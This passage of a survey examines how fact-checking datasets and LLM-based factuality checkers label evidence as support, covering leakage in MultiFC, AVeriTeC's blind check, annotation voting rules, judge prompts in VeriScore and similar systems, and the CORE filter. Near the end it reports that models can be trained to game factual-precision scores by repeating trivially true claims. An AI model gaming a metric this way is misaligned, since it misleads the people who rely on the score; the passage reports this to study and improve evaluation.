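In the most thorough study of this problem, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) asked whether automated systems could refute new misinformation. They set two requirements for the evidence in a dataset. It must be sufficient, so that a person could justify the verdict from it, and unleaked, meaning it contains no information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. A system that relies on a fact-checker's article will fail on a new claim, because nobody has written the article yet.

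Misinformation makes it hard to satisfy both requirements at once. One example is a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill 500,000 sharks. Before the fact-check, nobody had written that vaccine production would *not* kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

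Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles for 100 misinformation claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, to see how common such cases are. They set aside 25 claims that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the journalists had refuted them.

| Main strategy | Claims | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Showing that the claimant's source or reasoning does not bear the claim out | 35 | 47% |
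| Finding evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Showing that the claim comes from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Relying entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the refutation works only if the reader knows where the claim came from. One claim was that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The tax legislation behind it contains no such provision, but a passage from the law refutes the claim only for a reader who knows the two are connected. A dataset that stores the passage with the label "refuted" leaves out that connection. Sorting the claims involved some judgement, and in a pilot two of the researchers agreed on 9 claims out of 10.

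They then surveyed 16 datasets. Six contained no real misinformation, because the builders had made their false claims by altering true ones, by running a game or by rewording people's search queries. None of the other ten met both requirements:

- Two took their evidence from fact-checking articles, so it was sufficient but leaked.
- Two had annotators judge claims against sources such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. This evidence was unleaked, but often covered only part of the claim.
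- Three used the documents that the fact-checkers had consulted. Glockner and colleagues rated these unleaked but insufficient.
- Three relied on a search engine, and failed on both counts. MultiFC and X-Fact are in this group.

The problem also occurs in datasets built on fact-checkers' own documents, so careless search isn't the only cause. In UKP-Snopes, annotators found that 45.5% of the passages Snopes journalists had selected for their articles took no stance on the claim. Most of the claims were false, yet more passages supported the claim than refuted it. An article about a rumour naturally quotes the rumour and links to people repeating it, so even a well-chosen passage can contradict the verdict when read alone.

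MultiFC was the dataset they studied in detail. For its 16,244 misinformation claims, they counted a snippet as leaked if it came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true. An automatic search for certain web addresses and phrases found leaked snippets for 11,267 claims, which they report as 69.7%. Some came from other fact-checking sites. For the claim that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, a snippet from Truth or Fiction includes the words "The story is a hoax".

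Other leaked verdicts had spread further, including to Pinterest, where a snippet reads "Fake news reports that" the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group. Without its first four words, the snippet would appear to support the false claim. Removing the original fact-check from the search results doesn't prevent all such leaks because, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) notes, other organisations check the same claim or pass the verdict on.

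The automatic count was fairly reliable but too low overall. A leaked snippet was present in 97 of 100 flagged claims and in 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Applying both rates to the whole set gives an estimate that about 77% of claims have a leaked snippet.

Of the 100 unflagged claims, only 15 had original evidence refuting any part of them, and 10 of those also had leaked evidence. Glockner and colleagues found supporting evidence for 40 of the false claims. In 35 cases that evidence was itself misinformation, and in the other 5 the claim had become true after it was made. The borrowed label "false" is correct for these claims but doesn't match the evidence paired with them, at least when that evidence covers the whole claim. The study excluded true claims, so it can't show how many of MultiFC's "true" labels are paired with evidence that doesn't support the claim.

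A leaked snippet isn't mislabelled in this sense, because "The story is a hoax" does refute the story and so fits the label "false". But the leak hides how weak the other evidence is, and filtering out leaked snippets would leave more verdicts without evidence to justify them.

To test whether models used the leaks, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, to predict the verdict from the snippets, with and without the claim. Given both the claim and the snippets, BERT had a micro-F1 score (equivalent here to accuracy) of 59.3% on PolitiFact claims where the team had detected leaked evidence and 25.9% where they had not. On Snopes claims, the scores were 68.7% and 57.2%.

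The Snopes result is harder to interpret because most Snopes claims are false, especially those with leaks, and the model often just predicted "false". Its macro-F1 was slightly higher on the claims without leaks. To check that the mix of labels wasn't causing the effect, Glockner and colleagues also tested the models on the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the effect remained on both sites. Hansen and colleagues had already shown that models could predict MultiFC's verdicts from the snippets alone, and the leaks are one possible explanation.

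### AVeriTeC's blind check

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC partly in response to these findings. They also started from fact-checkers' articles, but used the published verdict as the label only if new annotators reached the same verdict from the collected evidence. No annotator worked on the same claim twice.

1. An annotator extracts the claim from the article and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. The annotator also records the date, the speaker and the fact-checker's verdict.
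2. Another annotator reads the article and breaks its reasoning into questions, then answers them from the sources it links to or from a Google search limited to pages published before the claim. The article itself and other fact-checks are off limits as evidence. This annotator then chooses a verdict, which may differ from the journalist's.
3. A third annotator sees only the claim, its metadata and the questions and answers. Without searching the web, this person writes a justification and gives a verdict.
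4. If the verdicts from steps 2 and 3 differ, new annotators repeat both steps and try to fill the gap in the evidence.
5. If the new verdicts still differ, the claim is dropped.

The guidelines allow the third annotator to use only a narrow range of common knowledge. This includes the fact that Canada is a country but not, in the guidelines' own example, that it is the third-largest country by area. If the evidence supports one part of a claim and leaves another part open, the annotator should choose "not enough evidence". On the bridge claim, an annotator who had read a fact-checker's account of the engineer's register might choose "supported" but record only the passage giving the opening year. The third annotator would see that the recorded evidence didn't give the construction time.

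The second annotator often seems to pick a firm verdict where the third finds too little evidence. The guidelines describe this as common and say it happens because the second annotator forgot to record something, relied on a detail that appears only in the article or overestimated the evidence. Between 24% and 28% of the claims in each part of the dataset went through a second round. Those figures cover every kind of disagreement, so they are an upper limit on the share of claims that would have had insufficient evidence without the check.

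It is also expensive. The annotators' work cost €40,835, or about €9 for each claim that survived, which helps explain AVeriTeC's small size.

AVeriTeC's agreement score of 0.619 covers the whole process, because the second set of annotators searched for evidence as well as judging it. Agreement between steps 2 and 3 would be weak evidence of reliability, because every claim on which the annotators in those steps still disagreed had been removed.

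### What the blind check misses

The third annotator judges the answers without having to open the source pages. Only 53% of the answers are copied from the source, while 26% are in the annotator's own words and 17% are a yes or no with an explanation. If the second annotator misread a page, or copied a sentence without the line that qualifies it, the answer can look sufficient when the source is not. The third annotator also has no way to notice evidence that was never recorded, such as a page that contradicts the others.

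A second annotator's check cannot catch a problem in a guideline that both annotators follow. AVeriTeC's guidelines allow annotators to label a claim "refuted" when no evidence directly contradicts it, provided the claim is extremely unlikely. They give the example "Shakira is Canadian", for which FEVER prescribed "not enough information". Two annotators who follow the AVeriTeC rule will agree on "refuted", so the label will pass the check.

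Some doubtful labels remain in AVeriTeC. In a sample of errors by automated systems, Usmanova and colleagues found a claim about a company lobbying against safety rules whose gold label was "conflicting evidence", although the evidence was all on one side. They attribute this to the label category, which covers misleading omissions as well as real conflicts.

The third annotator also cannot tell whether an answer was available when someone made the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues relied on the dates that Google assigns to pages, and acknowledge that these are sometimes wrong. They estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim earlier. Date errors also affected a 2024 competition based on the dataset. According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*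 (2024), an error with date formats let pages published after the claims, including fact-checks, into the documents supplied to competitors. The organisers later released a corrected collection.

Google's date filter often fails to exclude later information, even when the formats are right. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested it on 393 forecasting questions, with about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date. Some pages had been updated since publication. Others were old articles with a box of links to recent news, such as a 2016 article on North Korean missiles that displayed a headline about a launch in December 2023. The rate should be lower in AVeriTeC, because each annotator chooses only a few answers rather than a hundred pages.

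In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how often evidence for AVeriTeC's supported and refuted claims was published after the claim. They found a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 419 of those (18.8%) were later than the claim. The labels may still be correct, since later evidence can give sufficient support, but this evidence makes the task easier than it would have been at the time. The language model Qwen3-14B was 78.2% accurate when Lu and Setiawan gave it only evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% accurate when they gave it all the evidence.

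Much of that rise is unrelated to hindsight. Lu and Setiawan couldn't date any evidence to before the claim for 54% of the claims, so their filter had left the model with no evidence for those. On the remaining 1,152 claims, the gain was 3.1 points. They treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the filter also removed older pages they couldn't date.

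## How human annotation turns weak evidence into support

AVeriTeC's third annotator judges each claim only from the recorded evidence, which removes the main fault of a borrowed verdict. But annotators who read the passages can still label weak evidence as support, and how often they do depends partly on the task's design.

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark, is a useful case because *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) documents most of the choices made in building it. The researchers took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, had language models answer each question twice, and used another model to split the 170 answers into claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim against the same set of up to ten web pages, all from an approved list of mostly government, company, university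 and news sites. Of the 1,913 claims in the final dataset, 929 are labelled "supported", 250 "refuted" and 559 "not enough information". The other 175 are statements that cannot be true or false, such as opinions.

### The wording of the question

In JSFactCheckBench, a claim is "supported" if the selected evidence shows it to be correct. This standard is fairly strict, and each claim is meant to contain only one proposition, which leaves less room for partial support.

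*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for checking facts in conversation, uses a looser definition. It calls a reply supported if it "contains factual information which is valid in light of the evidence". Read literally, this requires only one valid fact. A reply saying that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction would count as supported even if the evidence gave only the opening year. The definition of "refuted" has the same form, so a reply with one correct fact and one wrong one fits both labels. However, Gupta and colleagues gave their workers examples with explanations, which may have taught a stricter reading.

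*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) paired each of 1,535 climate claims from the web with five Wikipedia sentences, and annotators labelled each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) found it unclear whether "supporting" means that a sentence establishes the claim or is merely consistent with it. For example, a sentence saying that steel bridges often took three to five years to build is consistent with the claim that a particular steel bridge took four years, but doesn't establish it.

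Calamai and colleagues traced to this ambiguity all 20 disagreements they examined between the language model GPT-4o-mini and Climate-FEVER's gold labels. In ten, the annotators had chosen "supported" and the model "not enough information", which is consistent with annotators accepting sentences that were merely in line with the claim. In the other ten, the annotators were more cautious, choosing "not enough information" where the model chose "refuted". The researchers deliberately selected these two kinds of disagreement and could see both answers as they judged. The result is good evidence that the wording causes trouble, but it doesn't show what share of the labels are wrong.

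### Missing labels

Climate-FEVER has no label for partial support, although Diggelmann and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieved sentences often cover only part of a claim. One claim in the dataset is that the melting Greenland ice sheet already contributes heavily to sea-level rise, and that losing all of it would raise the oceans by six metres and flood many of the world's largest cities. An annotator with a sentence about the six metres has to choose between "supported", which overstates the evidence, and "not enough information", even though the sentence supports part of the claim.

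Labels from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, give an idea of how much a middle label matters. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems answered questions and cited web passages for each sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human judges decided whether the first passage cited for a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. Of 6,742 sentences that the judges labelled from scratch, they marked 2,752 as fully supported and 1,652 as partially supported. Without the middle label, the same judges reading the same passages could have counted anywhere from 41% to 65% of the sentences as supported, depending on how they labelled the partial cases.

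Leaving out the "not enough information" label would do more damage. An annotator whose only passage says the bridge is north of the harbour would have to mark the claim about its opening year as supported or refuted, and would probably go by how plausible the claim sounds. Annotators for DRUID had labels for insufficient evidence and used them for about half of the relevant passages.

JSFactCheckBench has a "not enough information" label, but under its guidelines annotators count one kind of missing evidence as support. Some claims state that something has *not* happened, for example that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement, the annotator labels the claim "supported", gives no link and notes in a comment that the pages contained nothing about it. This is reasonable if an announcement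 would almost certainly have appeared in those pages. But the pages came from a single search query per claim, and Niwa and colleagues had removed all PDF files, a format that government agencies often use.

### Seeing an answer first

An annotator who already knows the verdict may read a passage as confirming it. This may partly explain why AVeriTeC's second annotators often chose firmer verdicts than the blind third annotators.

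A machine's suggestion may similarly influence judges. On 22 of the TREC topics, the judges labeled sentences from scratch. On another 14, they saw the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could keep or change it. The judges' labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of sentences in the first group and 72% in the second.

| Who labelled | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges working from scratch (6,742 sentences) | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
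| GPT-4o on the same sentences | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| Judges editing GPT-4o's labels (4,165 sentences) | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o on the same sentences | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

Because the two groups cover different topics, some of the 16-point rise in agreement may come from easier material. Comparing the judges with GPT-4o on the same sentences is safer. When the judges edited instead of working from scratch, the gap was 12 points instead of 17 on "no support" and 6 instead of 11 on "partial support", while the gap on full support hardly changed. So if the suggestions influenced the judges, they mostly shifted labels from "no support" to "partial support". A dataset that merges partial with full support would still end up with more "supported" labels.

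The suggestions did not necessarily make the labels worse. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 sentences on which a judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. For sentences labelled from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. For edited labels, the figures were 52% and 37%. The new judge found full support for half of the disputed sentences, whereas the original judges had marked 47% of them as having none. If the new judge was right, the original judges' mistakes on these sentences were mostly missed support, and a generous suggestion could have corrected some of them.

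However, the recheck covered only sentences where the judge disagreed with GPT-4o. If a judge accepted a wrong "full support" label that GPT-4o had suggested, that sentence was not rechecked, so the recheck could not detect false support labels caused by the suggestions.

JSFactCheckBench's annotators saw no suggested label, but they read the question and the model's full answer before judging a claim from it. They needed this context to work out what pronouns and omitted subjects referred to. However, the answer presents the claim as fact, surrounded by fluent text. Niwa and colleagues didn't test whether this swayed their annotators, but it did sway some language models. Given the quoted passage, the small Japanese model LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported". When the prompt also included the question and full answer, it labelled 93% "supported", despite an instruction not to treat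 the answer as evidence. The effect on two commercial models was much smaller, and people may well be less suggestible than LLM-jp-4.

### Outside knowledge and time limits

Some TREC judges chose full support for passages that gave none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on what they remembered about the topic. In one case, a judge had to decide whether the introduction to a list of Taylor Swift's boyfriends supported the sentence that she started dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. GPT-4o chose "no support", which the researchers considered correct. A judge who followed celebrity news could easily have filled in the missing name without noticing.

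Expertise can have the same effect. For the claim about Greenland, climate scientists labelled a sentence as supporting even though its figure for sea-level rise differed slightly from the claim's six metres. A specialist knows that such estimates vary and may reasonably read "six metres" as approximate. The guidelines would have to specify how large a difference is acceptable, because otherwise the same sentence could also support a claim of seven metres.

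Haste seems to cause mostly the opposite error, where annotators miss support that is there. Thakur and colleagues blame many wrong "no support" labels on careless reading, since the supporting words were often in the middle or at the end of the passage. One judge found no support for a sentence stating that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages.

FEVER's figures fit this pattern. Thorne and colleagues compared the regular annotators' work with that of experts who were given no suggested time limit. The experts also chose 95% of the sentences that the regular annotators picked, but the regular annotators missed more than a quarter of the experts' evidence.

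JSFactCheckBench's annotators spent an average of about three minutes on each claim. In that time they had to read the question and answer, look through up to ten pages and copy out a passage. The guidelines told them to take the pages in order and stop once they could decide. Stopping early saves money (each annotation cost about $2.50), but an annotator who accepts a weak passage on the second page won't see a passage on the seventh that contradicts it.

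### When one vote is enough

JSFactCheckBench labels each claim from three annotators' votes, and a "supported" or "refuted" vote outranks any "not enough information" votes. One "supported" vote and two "not enough information" votes therefore produce a gold label of "supported". The majority decides only when "supported" and "refuted" votes conflict. Votes that a claim cannot be true or false count only if all three annotators cast them, so a single "supported" vote can also outweigh two of those. These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

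Suppose that none of the pages supports a claim, but one contains a tangential passage that each annotator wrongly accepts 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three accepts it is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

while the chance that at least two do is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If each of three annotators independently has a 10% chance of marking an unsupported claim as supported, the one-vote rule gives a false support label to 27.1% of such claims, and majority voting to 2.8%. The 10% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual rate on the benchmark. The annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all three saw the same pages in the same order, and a passage that misleads one of them may well mislead the others. If they always made the same mistakes, both rules would give a false support label to 10% of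 these claims.

Niwa and colleagues justify the rule by noting that a "supported" or "refuted" vote comes with evidence and a "not enough information" vote doesn't. This is a good argument when annotators disagree because only some of them found the evidence. If one person finds the town engineer's register and two don't, the two failures are no reason to doubt the register. The amount of evidence that FEVER's regular annotators missed suggests that such failures are common.

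To see what the rule gains, suppose that each annotator finds and recognises good evidence 70% of the time when it exists. All three then miss it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases, whereas at least two miss it in 21.6%. For 1,000 invented claims, of which 700 have good evidence and 300 have only a tangential passage, the two rules would produce these errors:

| Rule | False support labels | Missed support labels | All errors |
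|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One vote is enough | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Majority | 8 | 151 | 160 |

On these assumptions, the one-vote rule makes fewer errors overall than the majority rule, and this would hold until about 44% of the claims had no good evidence. But most of its errors are false support, whereas nearly all of the majority rule's errors are missed support. The majority rule is therefore better for testing whether a verifier can spot inadequate evidence.

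The argument about searching is weaker when the other two annotators read the same passage and rejected it. They might have found the passage that gives only the bridge's location, decided that it didn't establish the opening year, and voted "not enough information". The rule discards these judgements about the evidence just as it discards a failed search. The argument doesn't apply at all to claims that something has not happened, because an annotator can label those "supported" without citing a passage.

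A cheap remedy would be to show the passage to a fourth person whenever only one annotator has voted "supported". In the example, exactly one of the three accepts the tangential passage 24.3% of the time. If the fourth person also accepts it 10% of the time, false support falls from 27.1% to about 5.2%, made up of 2.4% from these cases and 2.8% from cases where at least two of the three accept it. Good evidence that only one of the three recognised would still count if the fourth person recognised it too.

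Other datasets treat a lone "supported" vote differently. For DialFact's machine-generated claims, Gupta and colleagues use the majority of three votes as the label but keep the evidence that any of the three workers selected. If only one worker finds a decisive supporting sentence, the claim can be wrongly labelled "not enough information" with that sentence attached as evidence.

For claims written by people, Gupta and colleagues asked a worker to write a reply that fitted a given label. They kept the reply if either of up to two later workers chose that label, and dropped about 7% because neither did. The intended label thus counts as an extra vote. If the later workers had the same 10% error rate, a reply whose writer wrongly thought it was supported would be kept 19% of the time.

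Most evidence sentences in Climate-FEVER had only two votes, and Diggelmann and colleagues resolved ties as "not enough information", so both annotators usually had to accept a sentence before it counted as support. But one supporting sentence out of five was then enough to label the whole claim "supported", provided none of the others refuted it. If each annotator independently accepts a tangential sentence 10% of the time, both accept it 1% of the time, and at least one of five such sentences counts as support for 4.9% of claims. Partial support is the bigger problem, because a sentence that both annotators accept for one part of a claim then determines the label for all of it. Diggelmann and colleagues call this way of combining labels too naive, and say they assigned claim labels only to measure a baseline system.

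### Checking labels with the passage already chosen

To validate their labels, Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators independently relabel 50 claims. These annotators saw each claim with the passage used in the original judgement. The gold label and both new labels agreed on 47 of the 50 claims (94%).

Having new annotators judge the same passages is a useful check on how the original annotators read them. If the original annotators had often accepted passages that merely shared the claim's subject, strict readers should have noticed. But the new annotators didn't have to search, so their agreement doesn't show whether another page contradicted the claim, or whether claims labelled "not enough information" had good evidence on a page that all three original annotators had skimmed. They also knew that someone had chosen the passage as the basis for a decision, which may have made it look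 more decisive than it would have among ten pages.

The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial number of false support labels. Under the one-vote rule, almost every "not enough information" label means that nobody voted "supported". If the illustrative 10% rate of wrong votes were real, the benchmark's 559 such labels would be the 72.9% that escaped a wrong vote, and about 208 other claims would have false support labels. A random sample of 50 would then contain about five of those 208 claims. The new annotators disagreed with the gold label or with each other on three claims, but a sample would include three or fewer false support labels about one time in five by chance.

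Niwa and colleagues don't report which way the three disagreements went or how many gold labels depend on a single vote. Single-vote labels are the most worth checking, but a random sample of 50 may contain very few of them.

### Agreement on a lenient reading

Published agreement scores vary widely. All the scores below correct for chance, but they come from different measures and tasks, so small differences mean little.

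| Dataset | What the annotators labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| CFEVER (Chinese) | Claims | 0.79 |
| FEVER | Claims | 0.68 |
| DialFact, human-written | Replies in a conversation | 0.68 |
| DialFact, machine-generated | Replies in a conversation | 0.58 |
| Climate-FEVER | Claims paired with single sentences | 0.33 |

Climate-FEVER's score of 0.334 is an average over ten batches, whose scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.52. One of the better batches, at 0.43, went to two people who had done the task before, which Diggelmann and colleagues take as a sign that training helps. They attribute the low average to the difficulty of the task, although the unclear meaning of "supporting" probably contributed. Calamai and colleagues report that human annotations scored against the gold labels reach a macro-F1 of only about 68%, compared with 64% for the best language model they tested.

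Low agreement between annotators suggests that labels are unreliable, but annotators can also agree on wrong labels. *CFEVER* has the highest agreement score in the table. According to *CFEVER* (2024), its builders recruited nine people from their own university and trained them until they could apply the guidelines correctly without help. Such training reduces careless mistakes, but it also teaches annotators the trainers' reading of "supported", even if that reading is too lenient.

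Suppose two annotators judge 100 passages, of which 60 give sufficient support for the claim, 20 give partial support and 20 are unrelated. If both annotators count partial support as support, they agree on every passage and their kappa is 1, yet 20 of their 80 "supported" labels are wrong. If a strict annotator who labels all 100 passages correctly replaces one of them, the new pair agrees on 80 passages. Expected chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. The pair with a perfect annotator therefore looks much less reliable than the pair that shares 20 errors.

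A dataset builder who saw a kappa of 0.55 might retrain the annotator who disagreed with the rest of the team. If that annotator was strict and the others were lenient, retraining would raise agreement but make the labels worse. To find out which annotator is right, someone has to check whether each of the 20 disputed passages establishes every part of its claim.

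## How language models label evidence as support

Checkers of long answers use a language model to decide whether a passage establishes every part of a claim, which takes careful reading. The model's prompt replaces the annotators' guidelines. A lenient prompt causes the same errors as lenient guidelines, but there is usually no second annotator to disagree with the model's labels.

### From an answer to a score

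Wei and colleagues built SAFE in 2024 to check long answers against Google results. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024), keeps the same basic plan and is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), on making long answers more factual, takes it as the main measure, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims. It reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" or "the bridge" with a name. It skips advice, opinions and fiction, which no evidence could settle.
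2. A program searches Google for each claim word for word and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link.
3. A language model, the judge, compares the claim with all the results and labels it "supported" or "unsupported".
4. The program works out factual precision and combines it with a recall score, so that an answer can't do well by saying very little.

Before checking any evidence, SAFE extracts claims, rewrites vague references, and drops claims that seem not worth checking, each in a separate pass. Song and colleagues object that it extracts everything, including "I am 1000% better", and that the last pass drops claims that evidence could confirm or refute. When three raters compared SAFE's lists of claims with those from Song and colleagues' system, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

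It is less clear how well SAFE's labels match human ones. Song and colleagues point out that its builders tested it only on FActScore's biographies. *ElementCheck* compares SAFE and VeriScore more broadly, on human-labeled sentences from five sources, with both systems running on GPT-4o-mini. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences and the share of unsupported sentences that a checker labels correctly, so guessing scores about 50%. SAFE scored between 53% and 59%, and VeriScore between 68% and 70%. VeriScore gave verdicts on fewer of the sentences, so it may have skipped some hard ones.

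An error at any step can cause a claim to be wrongly labeled as supported. For example, FActScore's splitter produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Because the claim doesn't name Flaherty, a page about anyone else in that film would seem to support it. The search can return copies of the claim, or snippets that cut off a denial. The judge can accept partial support or fill gaps in the evidence from memory, as some TREC judges seem to have done.

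The judge model has many chances to make mistakes, because search results often don't settle the claim. Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims against the results that VeriScore's search returned. They labeled 55% of the claims supported and 2.8% contradicted. For 40%, at least one part of the claim had no evidence either way, and for 2.2% the results conflicted. On the 50 claims that all three people judged, they agreed unanimously on 82% (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73).

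### What the instructions count as support

VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support all of its parts, which is the standard for sufficient support. In brackets, Song and colleagues explain that this means no result contradicts any part. That is a much weaker test, since a claim about the year a bridge opened would pass it even if all ten results were about river traffic. Their definition of an inconclusive claim shows that they meant the stricter test, because it includes any claim with a part that the results neither support nor contradict.

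*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even stricter prompt. Its verifier checks whether a model's answer, rather than a web page, contains the facts that a good answer should include. This still requires deciding whether a text establishes a statement. All the essential facts must be explicit, and qualifiers such as "always" and "may" must match. Text that is "only topically related" counts as no support.

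Ma and colleagues use two versions of the prompt, one with a "partial support" label and one without. The label covers text that leaves out an essential fact or that requires a small, safe inference, such as from "turnover of $10 million" to "revenue of $10 million". In the version with two labels, the judge must label such cases "not support" unless it applies the rule loosely.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a more lenient standard in *From Evidence to Judgment*. Their prompt, which checks claims in a model's answer against retrieved documents, instructs the judge to "be generous" and count partial support. It lists seven ways for a document to qualify, including covering a meaningful portion of the claim or giving a range that includes the claim's figure. It also instructs the judge to include a document when in doubt.

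The table shows how the three sets of instructions would apply to the claim that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction, based on a reading of their wording, not on tests.

| Invented passage | VeriScore's rule | Ma and colleagues, two labels | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses the river north of the harbour | Unsupported | Not supported | Not supported |
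| Steel bridges of the period often took three to five years to build | Unsupported | Not supported | Debatable |
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | Unsupported | Not supported | Supported |
| Engineer's register: work begun May 1928, opened May 1932 | Supported | Debatable | Supported |

With the generous prompt, the model wrongly labels the passage that gives only the opening year as support. It may also wrongly label the remark about steel bridges as support, because four years falls within the range, although the prompt excludes documents about a different entity. With the strict prompt, the model may miss the support in the register, which gives two dates but not the four-year figure.

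Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an upper bound on strict grounding. Their judge is given only documents that an earlier step marked as supporting or partly supporting an answer to the question. A panel of language models made those marks, though the prompt attributes them to human experts. People checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92%. The researchers expect the misdescription to have little effect because the judge is asked to check the claim, not the marks.

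Two language models can also apply the same instructions differently. Ma and colleagues compared labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model on cases where the two disagreed. Experts preferred Gemini's label 281 times and Qwen's 225 times, with 31 ties. The researchers then used Gemini's labels as the gold labels for training the verifier.

Language models can be either more lenient or stricter than people when judging support. GPT-4o found more support than the human judges at TREC, but *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a stricter model. In a sample of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the human annotator considered supported. The paper attributes this to the model applying a rule against overstated claims to borderline cases that the annotator accepted.

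### Ten snippets, ten chances to be wrong

Showing a judge more snippets gives it more chances to find real support, but also more chances to accept a bad snippet. Suppose that none of ten snippets supports the claim, that the judge wrongly accepts each one 3% of the time, and that a single acceptance is enough. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false support label is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} = 0.26$$

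When one supporting snippet is enough to accept a claim, a judge that correctly rejects 97% of unhelpful snippets still accepts 14% of unsupported claims with five snippets per claim, 26% with ten and 46% with twenty. Ma and colleagues' verifier has the same weakness, because it splits a long answer into blocks and keeps the best label that any block receives.

Real mistakes are less independent than this. VeriScore's judge reads all ten results together, and several may be copies of one page. *ElementCheck* tests the effect of doubling the number of snippets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and no second check of doubtful sentences.

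| Snippets | Supported sentences labelled correctly | Unsupported sentences labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 94.5% | 16.1% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 10.9% | 80.3% |

In this test, the judge accepted 84% of the unsupported sentences when given ten snippets and 89% when given twenty, so the share it caught fell from 16.1% to about 11%. If each snippet had been an independent chance to go wrong, that share would have fallen to 0.161², or 2.6%. Accuracy still rose because most of the sentences were supported, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen twenty snippets.

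A second search for the parts of a sentence that the first ten snippets had left unresolved helped much more. With it, the system caught 52% of the unsupported sentences, but it recognised fewer of the supported ones (88.9%, down from 94.5%).

Using fewer snippets would also lose some good evidence, though the last results contribute little. In the human study by Song and colleagues, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth 13.3%. Another option is to use several judges. Mishra and colleagues count a document as support only if at least two of three models agree. If each model wrongly accepted 3% of unhelpful snippets, independently of the others, that rule would reduce false support from 26% of unsupported claims to 2.6%. Models given the same lenient prompt probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller.

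### Claims that almost any page supports

Splitting a sentence into claims can raise its factual precision even when every label is correct. SAFE extracted four claims from a sentence about a museum on Saint Helena: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Almost any page that mentions the house supports the first claim. If only the last claim is unsupported, the sentence scores 75%, even though its main assertion has no support.

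Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *CORE* that models can exploit factual precision scores by repeating obvious facts. A biography of Joe Biden that said "Biden is a human" ten times, they point out, would have perfect factual precision. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, it wrote that he is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. Models they trained to write this way easily scored over 80%.

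These support labels are all correct, because the evidence establishes that Rami plays football. Precision is misleading here because it gives a trivial claim the same weight as a difficult one.

CORE is a filter that sits between the splitting and the checking. It drops claims that don't follow from the original sentence, and if one claim implies another, it keeps only one of them. It chooses the set with the greatest total weight, where the weight of a claim c is

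$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

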